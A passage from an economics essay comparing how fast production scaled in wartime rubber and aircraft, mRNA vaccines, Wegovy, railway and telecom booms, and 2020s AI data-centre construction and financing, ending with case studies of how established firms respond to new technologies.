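| 1943 | about 230,000 | 10 |
| 1944 | about 750,000 | 3.3 |
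| 1945 | about 820,000 | 1.1 |

Output was negligible in the first year, while the plants were under construction, and then rose tenfold as they opened. The average multiplier of 4.65 does not show this uneven growth. At the end of 1942, many people judged the programme a failure. Denain and Rivière describe it as a four-year effort, even with government money and wartime urgency.

The supply of butadiene limited how fast synthetic rubber production could grow. Chemists could make butadiene from petroleum or grain alcohol, and oil companies and farm-state politicians fought over which method the government should choose, so it paid for both. The alcohol plants were simpler to build and supplied most of the butadiene in 1943. The petroleum plants were cheaper to run but took longer to finish. As with uranium at Oak Ridge, an inferior method was worth having because it was ready sooner.

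Synthetic rubber, unlike bombers, still had buyers when the war ended. The government sold its plants to private companies in 1955, and the industry kept growing.

### How much did wartime producers learn?

The labour needed per unit fell quickly in many wartime factories. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours to make a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. At Republic, the hours needed to make a P-47 fighter fell from 22,200 to 9,100. Economists later used figures like these as classic evidence for the learning curve, but it is disputed how much of the improvement came from experience.

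The gains in the official figures for Liberty ships came from other changes as well as learning. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined wartime records of yard investment and ship quality. He found that the estimated rate of learning changed once he accounted for new equipment, and that the yards had achieved part of the gain by lowering quality. Some hulls and decks later cracked along poor welds.

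Aircraft data have a different flaw, because the government gave more orders to plants it expected to perform well. A plant could therefore have high output because it was efficient, rather than the reverse. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) addresses this problem with monthly records from 61 plants. Generals chose between more bombers and more fighters for military reasons, not because of conditions at a particular plant. Ilzetzki therefore used the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft to isolate changes in demand that the plant itself did not cause.

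An extra 1% of demand raised total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by about a third of 1% at the average plant. The effect on productivity growth over the following year was 60–100% larger at plants already running close to full capacity. Those plants had the most to gain from better methods because they could not add another shift. They outsourced about 10% of their production hours within six months of a rise in demand, and they limited absenteeism better than plants with spare capacity.

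Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, and by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. It had grown by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. His main explanation is that factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and switch again when the military wanted something else. Other causes he gives include shortages, firms hoarding materials, and production lines that kept stopping and starting (quoted in Conversable Economist, *How WWII Reduced US Productivity*, 2023).

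The wartime part of Field's estimate depends on how he values weapons. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24, and it flew further and carried more. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, the higher price reflected better quality. If it was worth only two, part of the price was inflation and productivity was lower. No market ever tested this, because the government was the only buyer. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025), he accepts that the year-by-year wartime figures are uncertain and puts more weight on the comparison between 1941 and 1948, when factories mostly made civilian goods. His 2018 estimate for that comparison was a fall of only 0.55% a year, but it left out government-owned factories.

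The two findings are compatible because Ilzetzki follows particular models on individual production lines, where productivity rose, while Field counts the whole sector, including what firms lost whenever they closed one line and started another. A company can expect the gains Ilzetzki measured if it scales up one settled design, but may lose them if it keeps changing its product. Field also argues that most wartime learning was specific to a product and became useless when production stopped.

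### Covid vaccines

The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 were the fastest recent scale-up. They carry genetic instructions for one of the virus's proteins, wrapped in tiny droplets of fats called lipids. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for general use before, so manufacturers had no large factories for them.

Companies and governments saved time by building capacity before they knew whether the vaccines worked. If the trials had failed, the companies would have had to discard most of their early production. Moderna signed a manufacturing agreement with Lonza, a Swiss contractor, in May 2020, almost three months before its large clinical trial began. In July the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine, which Pfizer had developed with the German company BioNTech. In August the government agreed to pay Moderna about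 $1.5 billion for the same number of doses. The first results from the large trials came in November, and American regulators authorised both vaccines in December.

Official counts of doses delivered within the United States show what happened next.

| Month | Doses delivered |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | 12 million |
| January 2021 | 38 million |
| February 2021 | 46 million |
| March 2021 | 99 million |
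| April 2021 | 110 million |

From March the totals include some doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which uses a different technology. Monthly deliveries almost tripled between January and April, and by late spring the country had more vaccine than people were willing to take. Pfizer and BioNTech made about 3 billion doses in 2021.

Existing factories made this speed possible. In autumn 2020 BioNTech bought a working biotechnology plant in Marburg, Germany, from the drug company Novartis and took on its trained staff. By February 2021 it was making vaccine there. Pfizer also shortened its production cycle, and got a fifth more doses from the same vials when regulators agreed that each held six doses instead of five.

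Inputs were the main constraint. Pfizer had planned to make 100 million doses by the end of 2020 but halved the target, partly because its suppliers took longer than expected to expand. Specialised lipids were especially scarce because chemical firms had previously made them only in small amounts. Filters and the disposable plastic bags that line mixing tanks also ran short. The US government used its emergency powers to give vaccine makers' orders priority. This helped American factories, but some foreign manufacturers complained that they couldn't get supplies. At the end of 2021 fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

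### Weight-loss drugs

By contrast, American patients struggled for more than three years to get Wegovy, a weight-loss injection from the Danish company Novo Nordisk, even though the drug was proven, very profitable and easy to sell, and its maker had plenty of money.

Wegovy is one of the GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a hormone that reduces appetite. Its active ingredient, semaglutide, was already on sale as the diabetes drug Ozempic, so the company knew how to make it. Wegovy went on sale in the United States in June 2021, and demand exceeded supply almost at once. That December, a contractor that filled the injection devices stopped production because of quality problems. US regulators listed the drug as in shortage from March 2022 and did not declare the semaglutide shortage over until February 2025.

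| Year | Wegovy sales (billion kroner) | Novo Nordisk's capital expenditure (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| 2022 | 6.2 | 12.1 |
| 2023 | 31.3 | 25.8 |
| 2024 | 58.2 | 47.2 |

Novo Nordisk roughly doubled its capital expenditure every year, and Wegovy sales grew fivefold in 2023, faster than wartime rubber production grew on average. The shortage lasted because demand grew even faster. Patients inject Wegovy every week, whereas vaccination initially required two doses. In the United States, where each pen holds one dose, a million patients use 52 million pens a year.

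New plants could not help quickly. In November 2023 Novo Nordisk announced a 42-billion-kroner expansion at Kalundborg in Denmark, to open in stages between the end of 2025 and 2029. In June 2024 it announced a $4.1 billion plant in North Carolina for filling injection pens, due for completion between 2027 and 2029. The American shortage ended before either was ready, so the extra supply must have come mainly from existing sites, outside contractors and expansions that had begun earlier. Novo Nordisk's controlling shareholder also bought Catalent, a large contract manufacturer, for $16.5 billion and sold three of its plants to Novo Nordisk. The price suggests that getting working factories a few years sooner was very valuable.

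A lack of cash does not explain the delay. In 2023 Novo Nordisk returned about 60 billion kroner to its shareholders, more than twice what it spent on plants and equipment. It could probably have expanded sooner if it had foreseen the demand, but earlier obesity drugs had sold poorly, and nobody had promised to buy the extra output. Patents also barred other firms from selling generic copies in the United States, although special rules let pharmacies mix their own versions during the shortage.

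### What the fast cases had in common

| Case | Factories | Who carried the risk of unsold output | From commitment to high output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bombers | New building, experienced car engineers | Government | 3 years |
| Liberty ships | Mostly new yards | Government | 2 years |
| Synthetic rubber | New plants | Government | 2 to 3 years |
| mRNA vaccines | Mostly existing drug plants | Governments and companies | About 1 year |
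| Wegovy | Existing plants, with new ones under construction | The company | Over 3 years |

The vaccines scaled up fastest, and they relied most on converted plants. An existing factory already has staff, permits and suppliers, so converting one saves more than construction time. But conversion helps only to the extent that the old and new products are similar. Ford had some of the best production engineers in the world and still needed three years to reach full output of a machine unlike anything it had made.

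Every case except Wegovy had a guaranteed buyer. The guarantee provided money and also removed the fear of building too much. Wartime aircraft companies mostly worked under contracts that repaid their costs plus a fixed fee, while Novo Nordisk would have had to pay for every empty factory itself.

Governments in a hurry also accepted a lot of waste. Near the end of the war, crews flew some new aircraft straight from the factory to Arizona for scrapping. The US government backed several Covid vaccines in parallel, and some never reached American patients. A contractor in Baltimore spoiled about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in a single mix-up.

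The hardest condition to meet was having existing suppliers. Shipbuilders could get steel because the country already had a large steel industry, though even steel ran short. Butadiene and vaccine lipids had to come from industries that barely existed, and waiting for them delayed everything else.

Wartime governments could also free resources by banning other uses of them, which no private company can do. In 1939 the American car industry used 18% of the country's steel and 80% of its rubber. Many small engineering firms preferred familiar work for the car industry to military work, and aircraft makers struggled to find subcontractors while car production continued. In February 1942 the government stopped the production of civilian cars. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars rose from 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944, then fell to 2.7% by 1948.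 A company with a new invention would have to outbid other users of steel, machine tools and skilled workers, which takes longer and raises prices.

These cases probably make scale-up look easier than it is, though Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether their six cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide for robots. Historians and forecasters study such cases because output rose, and they rarely include less successful efforts. Brewster, an American aircraft maker with large wartime orders, was so badly run that the navy took over its management in 1942 and ended its contracts in 1944. In New Orleans, the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins won a contract for 200 Liberty ships and began building an enormous yard. The government cancelled the contract in July 1942, citing a shortage of steel, before the yard had delivered any ships.

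## Privately financed construction booms, from railways to AI data centres

Private investors have put much larger shares of national income into railways and AI data centres than the 0.4% of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took in their peak years. Railway companies and data-centre builders mostly lacked the government purchase guarantees that helped wartime factories and vaccine makers expand quickly.

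### How large the booms were

Published figures for the same boom can differ by a factor of two or more, mainly because some are averages over many years and others cover only the busiest year.

| Boom | Average share of GDP | Peak share of GDP | What happened to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 4.6% (1845–50) | 7.3% (1847) | Shares fell 64% |
| US railways | 2.2–2.5% (about 1865–90) | 5–6% (early 1870s) | A third of bonds stopped paying interest |
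| US electrification | 1.1% (1905–25) | – | 53 holding companies failed after 1929 |
| US telecoms | 0.8% to just over 1% (1996–2003) | 1–1.5% (about 2000) | 23 companies went bankrupt |
| US AI data centres | 3.6% (2025–32, projected) | – | – |

The British percentages come from yearly figures in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). The AI projection comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September. Under that projection, data centres would take a larger average share of GDP than any earlier American infrastructure boom, but a smaller share than British railways took in the late 1840s.

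The historical averages are approximate. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put US railways at 2.4% of GDP, interstate highways at 1.6% and telecoms at 0.8%. By September his figures were 2.2% for railways and just over 1% for each of the other two, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. The electrification figure comes from the March draft, so it may be off by a similar amount.

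AI spending can look larger or smaller than the dot-com boom, depending on which investment is counted as part of that boom. Telecoms investment alone peaked at 1–1.5% of GDP, but all US investment in computers, software and communications equipment reached 4.6% at the end of 2000.

### Britain's railway mania

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the records show how long each stage took.

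| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment, share of GDP | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1850 | 8 | 2.5% | 6,621 |

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, parliamentary authorisations in 1846 and spending in 1847. Openings peaked in 1848, when 1,400 miles entered service. Construction usually began about a year after Parliament approved a line and took several more years. At the peak, according to Odlyzko, railway labourers outnumbered soldiers in the British army by about two to one.

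With that money and labour, the rail network tripled in six years. It grew by a factor of 1.2 a year, doubling every 44 months, about as fast as US fighter plane production before the wartime surge. Spending grew much faster, by a factor of 1.7 a year between 1843 and 1847.

The construction boom also outlasted investors' enthusiasm. Railway companies spent as much in 1850 as in 1845, because finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it.

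Most railway investors did badly. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, blames poor forecasts more than fraud, although there was plenty of fraud. Promoters had promised that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Costs were 50–100% higher, and revenues on the new lines were mostly £1,000–1,500 a mile. Annual revenue before running costs was therefore about 2.5–5% of the cost of a line, instead of the promised 10%. Government bonds paid about 3% at the time.

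An earlier British railway boom had ended better. Railway spending reached 2% of GDP in 1838, after share prices had crashed, but many lines became profitable within a few years. Investors in 1845 could thus remember a recent crash that had proved a false alarm.

### American railways, electricity and telecoms

The American railway network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, according to Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). A railway could skip dividends in a weak year but still had to pay interest to its bondholders, so poor traffic could bankrupt it.

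Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the United States, had promised to raise $100 million for a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By early 1873 he had raised only $14 million, and he began lending the railway his depositors' money. His bank closed that September. Within two years a third of American railway bonds were no longer paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost stopped.

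Ahamed estimates that the crash set the network back by half a decade. Building then revived, with further booms and busts up to the 1890s. Ahamed puts peak spending at nearly 5% of GDP, while Justin Fox, in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), puts it near 6%. In Fox's data, spending fell to 0.3% after the crisis of 1893.

American railway construction stopped more abruptly after 1873 than British construction had after 1845, probably in part because it relied heavily on new borrowing. A company that has already raised its money can keep building while its share price falls, but one that has to sell more bonds every few months can't.

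In electricity, the largest losses came from holding companies, which owned shares in local power companies, often through several layers. After the 1929 stock market crash, 53 of them failed with $1.7 billion of securities outstanding, and another 23 stopped paying interest, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. But the power stations kept running, and the industry was still growing quickly in 1950.

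Power companies' customers gained more from electrification than the companies' investors did. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* points out that factories redesigned around electric motors became much more productive, but the power companies could charge only a regulated price per kilowatt-hour.

Telecoms companies built far ahead of demand. Listed American firms raised their capital expenditure from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. When the sector crashed in 2002, customers were using only 2.7% of its optical fibre, according to the World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026). The industry owed about $1 trillion, and 23 companies went bankrupt.

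People still use some of that fibre, and even some railway infrastructure from 1873. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) therefore separates the question of whether a technology survives from whether its investors overpaid. An investment crash may delay a technology's spread by several years and then give later users cheap access to what the first investors built.

The end of an investment boom can also hurt the wider economy. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when past booms ended. Its sample includes mining and property booms as well as the dot-com boom.

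### Spending on AI data centres

Data centres are the best-measured case, because a few listed companies do most of the spending and report it every quarter. The largest owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The table uses figures from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

| Year | Capital expenditure of the five firms | Annual multiplier | Relative to US GDP |
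|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | – | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 1.5 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.7 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.0 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 1.4 | 3.4% |

Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for the same companies are slightly higher, at $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and more than $800 billion in 2026. Some of the gap probably comes from Microsoft and Oracle, whose financial years don't match the calendar year. All these totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

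From 2023 to 2026, spending grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, almost exactly as fast as British railway spending did from 1843 to 1847. This is much faster than the usual weak link between share prices and investment would suggest.

The percentages in the last column divide worldwide spending by American GDP, so they overstate the burden on the US economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* counts only investment within the United States, and puts it at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues cited forecasts that data-centre spending would rise from 0.5% of GDP to between 0.8% and 1.3% over five years. Epoch AI's first-quarter estimate was already above that range, though the two use somewhat different definitions.

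Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $41 billion. Chips and other computing equipment account for $28 billion of that, the buildings for about $11 billion and the power supply for $2 billion.

The projected average of 3.6% of GDP assumes that the United States completes 183 gigawatts of new capacity by 2032, compared with about 57 gigawatts installed now. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the new capacity would cost $7.5 trillion. The full projection is $10.3 trillion because it also includes early work on another 118 gigawatts that would open later.

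A crash in AI investment would leave less lasting infrastructure than the railway and telecoms crashes did. Buildings and grid connections can last for decades, but about two-thirds of the money goes on equipment that may be obsolete within a few years.

### From cash flow to borrowed money

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for data centres mostly out of their profits. They had less debt than other large American companies, and lenders considered them very safe. But in 2026 their combined capital expenditure was on course to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Epoch AI expected this to happen in the third quarter.

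Outside investors now supply much of the difference. In many projects, a developer or infrastructure fund owns the building and a technology company signs a long lease, so the owner can borrow against the promised rent. Many of these loans are private credit, made directly by investment funds rather than banks. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion.

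Owners often place a data centre in a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds only that project. If the project fails, its lenders can normally claim that company's assets but not those of the technology firm behind it, unless the firm has given a guarantee.

Morgan Stanley has forecast that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers' expansion will need from 2025 to 2028. About 40% of the total would be debt. Debt may cover 70–80% of the cost of the buildings and power supply, because outside lenders finance these while the technology companies tend to buy the chips with their own money. The credit rating agency Moody's has counted about $970 billion of lease commitments among the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets.

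Smaller AI companies benefit indirectly from hyperscalers' reputation with lenders, which made data-centre construction possible. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit ratings when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote the March draft, so they would have struggled to borrow on this scale. They rented computing power from hyperscalers instead.

### How one deal works

Meta's Hyperion project, a campus of about two gigawatts, shows how these arrangements fit together. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft describes the deal:

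1. Meta, at first the sole owner, sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The resulting joint venture is called Beignet.
2. In October 2025 Beignet borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds that mature in 2049. The debt equals about 90% of the project's $30 billion value.
3. Meta agreed to rent the whole campus from 2029 under five successive four-year leases.
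4. Meta may give up some or all of the campus whenever a lease ends. Beignet would then put that part up for sale, and Meta would have to cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum value.

The guarantee gives lenders most of the security of a 20-year lease, while Meta keeps the right to leave. Standard & Poor's therefore rated the bonds only one notch below Meta's own debt. Under American accounting rules, neither the future leases nor the guarantee counted as debt on Meta's balance sheet, even though Meta will have to pay for one or the other.

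This flexibility is expensive. Beignet pays interest of 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Over the life of the bonds, the difference comes to more than $5 billion, which Meta will pay through its rent. In return, Meta keeps its reported debt low, which Van Nieuwerburgh argues helps it retain the high share price of a software company.

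The $30 billion probably excludes most of the chips. At $41 billion a gigawatt, a complete two-gigawatt campus would cost $82 billion, including about $26 billion for buildings and power supply.

### The autumn of 2026

Borrowing makes a building boom more sensitive to investors' mood, which worsened in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

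Yet investors still bought shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, when it went public on 19 November in the largest flotation on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

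Even a flotation of that size is small compared with the cost of construction. If Anthropic spent the whole $81 billion on data centres, it could buy about two gigawatts, or 1% of the new capacity in Van Nieuwerburgh's projection.

### How fast builders can work

Builders have taken less than two years to turn empty land into some of the largest operating AI data centres, according to Epoch AI, which tracks them with satellite images and permits. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The highest electrical power at any site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The difference suggests that computing capacity per watt rises about 40% a year, so better chips account for part of the growth.

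These records describe only the largest site. If the United States adds 183 gigawatts to its existing 57 over seven years, total capacity will double about every three years and five months. A company can build one giant campus quickly by outbidding other buyers for scarce parts and workers, but the whole industry can't speed up this way because its companies would be bidding against each other.

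Data centres could expand this fast because most of the necessary industries already existed. Chip factories were producing advanced processors before the boom, and construction firms had been building data centres for years. The hyperscalers also had customers, staff and sites. A new kind of power plant would have few of these advantages, so it would probably expand more slowly at first, even if investors provided as much money.

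Even with this head start, four kinds of shortage can delay data centres:

- **Grid connections.** Securing enough power, access to transmission lines and the necessary permits can take several years, longer than constructing the building.
- **Turbines.** A developer can avoid part of the wait for the grid by generating its own electricity from gas, but only a few companies make large gas turbines.
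- **Memory chips.** AI processors need a specialised type of memory, which three companies supply almost entirely. The most advanced processors also depend heavily on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.
- **Electricians.** An American apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so the trade can't grow as quickly as a factory workforce that needs only basic training.

The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, shows how schedules can slip. Its first 1.2 gigawatts were due by March 2026, but full power may not arrive until mid-2027. The developers also dropped an expansion of almost a gigawatt after securing finance for it. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) attributes this to both operational and financial problems.

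Data centres may also be taking workers and money from other builders. US data-centre construction more than doubled in two years to $85 billion a year, while all other construction fell by 8%, according to IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026). Housing accounted for $29 billion of the fall. These totals alone don't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to competition from data centres.

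### Is money or supply the limit?

For the largest companies, physical supply probably limits growth more than money does. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Aldasoro and colleagues found that, at the start of that year, private lenders charged AI-related companies about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Lenders would probably have charged AI companies more if they had been running short of money for AI.

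When parts are scarce, some of any extra spending goes to higher prices rather than more output. The doubling of capital expenditure in 2026 therefore doesn't mean companies built twice as much.

Finance could still suddenly become the limit. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry will need annual revenue of about $3.7 trillion by 2032 to earn the expected return on its investment. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in around $100 billion a year, and their revenue would have to grow by about 80% annually to reach that level. Some firms have less room for error. By late 2025 Oracle's capital expenditure was 46.5% of its revenue, a higher share than the telecoms company WorldCom ever reached in the 1990s.

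Share prices also suggest that a fall in AI investment would be hard for investors to avoid. The beta of listed data-centre property companies, which measures how strongly their shares move with the market, has risen from about 0.5 to around 1. Pástor and Veronesi found the same pattern in railway and internet shares.

A shortage of turbines slows construction gradually, but a loss of confidence can stop new projects within months, as it did in 1873. The AI boom resembles the American railway boom more than it did in 2023, because lenders now provide so much of the money.

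### Inferring expectations from investment

A company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars presumably expects to earn it back. Wachter and Wachter use this idea to estimate how much more productive the hyperscalers expect AI to become. In their model, the AI sector's output depends on its productivity *z* and its capital *K*:

output = z^(1−α) · K^α

Here α measures how much capital contributes to output. Firms keep adding capital until the extra output from one more dollar of it equals the yearly cost of holding it:

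α · (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

The cost is the return investors require, *r*, plus the share of capital that wears out each year, δ. If neither changes, the ratio of *z* to *K* must stay the same, so a firm that wants 2.7 times as much capital must expect 2.7 times the productivity. Wachter and Wachter find that it takes a jump of about this size to justify the spending they estimate for 2027.

That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If these chances are independent, no further jump and two further jumps each have a 25% probability. The additional growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points across these scenarios. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

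Only the first jump comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability to represent great uncertainty and to fit the wide range of industry forecasts, so the higher growth figures are much weaker evidence of what companies believe.

The model may also explain why interest rates have been such an unclear signal about AI. Uncertainty about whether growth will speed up makes safe bonds more attractive, which offsets much of the upward pressure on rates. The safe rate therefore rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points.

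Even the factor of 2.7 depends on the assumption that firms maximise their value without worrying about rivals. Ahamed argues that AI companies may know they are collectively building too much, but continue because each hopes to be among the winners. If so, their spending partly reflects fear of falling behind, and the productivity gain they expect may be smaller than the model implies.

Investment is evidence of what companies expect, but those expectations can be wrong. In 1847, British investors put 7.3% of GDP into railways. Any model that infers expectations from investment would imply that they had very high expectations, but the new lines earned roughly half the revenue that promoters had promised.

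## How large firms enter a new field and how fast they hire

The hyperscalers could raise spending quickly because data centres were already part of their business. An established firm faces a harder choice when somebody else proves a technology that could replace its own product. It has money, factories and staff, but it also has customers for the old product and managers who know how to make it. Most studies of how such firms respond follow a single industry.

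### How the leaders in chip-making equipment lost their lead

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They collected cost and sales data for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The technology changed in four waves, and a new company took the lead each time.

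| Type of machine | Leader and its share of sales | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares cover sales up to 1986, when the last type was still new. In nearly every case the old leader spent heavily on the next machine, so lack of investment doesn't explain the pattern. Henderson and Clark blame "architectural innovation", in which the parts of a product stay much the same but have to work together in a new way. Engineers who know the parts well can easily miss such a change.

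Their main example is Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. A contact aligner presses the mask that carries the pattern against the wafer, which can damage the mask. A proximity aligner holds the mask slightly above the wafer, so the mechanism that sets the gap has to be far more accurate. Kasper slightly modified its old mechanism and sold it as a new feature. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed their processing, which had caused most of the problems with its earlier machines. Its engineers then examined Canon's proximity aligner and dismissed it as a copy of their own, overlooking the redesigned gap mechanism. These mistakes contributed to Kasper's exit from the industry in 1981, as did management changes and manufacturing problems.

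A firm can take years to recover from this kind of mistake. Xerox invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers, but it took almost eight years to produce a copier that could compete with the small ones rivals launched in the mid-1970s, and it lost half its market share in that time.

### Competing with one's own product

Even a firm that understands a new technology may have reason to delay. Suppose it earns $60 million a year from an old product and could earn $100 million from a new one that replaces it. The firm would gain only $40 million a year by switching, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million. Economists call this loss of existing sales cannibalisation. It matters less if a rival is about to launch the new product, because the firm will then lose the $60 million whatever it does.

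*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured these opposing incentives among hard disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Cannibalisation explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers. Igami's 2013 draft reports that across five drive sizes, only about half of the established firms ever adopted a new size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

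The 57% comes from a simulation of one change, from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami estimated how readily buyers switched between the two and how much profit each type of firm could make, then found the adoption costs that best explained what firms had done. He used those costs to simulate an industry in which established firms ignored the damage to their old sales, and compared it with the original. The result therefore depends on firms having looked ahead and weighed profits roughly as the model assumes.

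According to the draft, established firms needed to spend less than half as much as newcomers to start making the new drives. The newcomers' figure includes the cost of setting up a business, much of which they could recover by selling the business, so the difference doesn't prove that established firms were better at innovation.

Firms that delay may also end up never entering. In Igami's estimates, the chance that an established firm would adopt the new drive rose to 37% a year around 1988, then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen companies were making the drives, and another entrant could expect little profit. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical study, finds that a newcomer can time its entry so that the established firm responds late or not at all.

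The leading firms' slowness did not necessarily delay the technology in either industry, because newcomers supplied the new machines and drives. An established firm's hesitation matters more when newcomers need that firm's help to build the product at scale.

### When established firms win

Established typesetting firms survived changes that might have been expected to ruin them. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the industry from 1886 to 1990. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) summarises Tripsas's finding that the established firms invested at least as much as newcomers in each new generation of machines but made technically worse products.

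The old firms' libraries of typefaces protected them. Printers who bought new machines still wanted high-quality type, and the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *Typographer's View of Phototypesetting* describes typographers who might accept results "as good as" the old ones but not worse. In Convergence's *How Firms Adapt To Technology* (2021), Tripsas explains that rivals found the libraries hard to copy, which gave the old firms time to catch up. When Adobe developed desktop publishing, it licensed fonts, some dating from the 1800s, from Mergenthaler Linotype.

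Management researchers use the term "complementary assets" for what a firm needs besides an invention to profit from it, such as factories, sales networks and experience with regulators. Selling human insulin required all three. In 1978 the start-up Genentech made it with genetically engineered bacteria and licensed the method to Eli Lilly, which already dominated the American insulin market. Lilly could run the clinical trials, manufacture the drug and sell it to doctors who knew the company. American regulators approved the drug in October 1982, four years after the laboratory success.

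*Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* tested the prediction that established industries would do better after a radical change if the new technology needed specialised assets, and worse if ordinary ones were enough. Data from several industries over 26 years broadly supported this.

Valuable assets can also lead a firm to choose the wrong version of a technology. Wu and colleagues describe how NCR, which made mechanical cash registers, bought an early computer company in 1953. The subsidiary's computer used binary arithmetic, which frightened NCR's salesmen, so the subsidiary designed a decimal one. Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989, but because the company made its money from film, its managers wouldn't sell a digital camera until it could produce an instant print. Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001. Kodak, which invented the first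 digital camera in 1975, promoted hybrids of film and digital photography in the early 1990s and filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012.

A large firm's contribution to a scale-up is therefore easier to predict from whether the new product needs the assets the firm already owns than from its research budget, which is a poor guide.

### What one industry's history can support

A study of one industry can show that a mechanism exists, and sometimes how strong it was there, but not how often large firms fail. Researchers chose chip-making equipment and disk drives partly because the leading firms changed so often, and industries whose leaders adapted smoothly are less interesting to study. Henderson and Clark called for tests of their idea in other industries.

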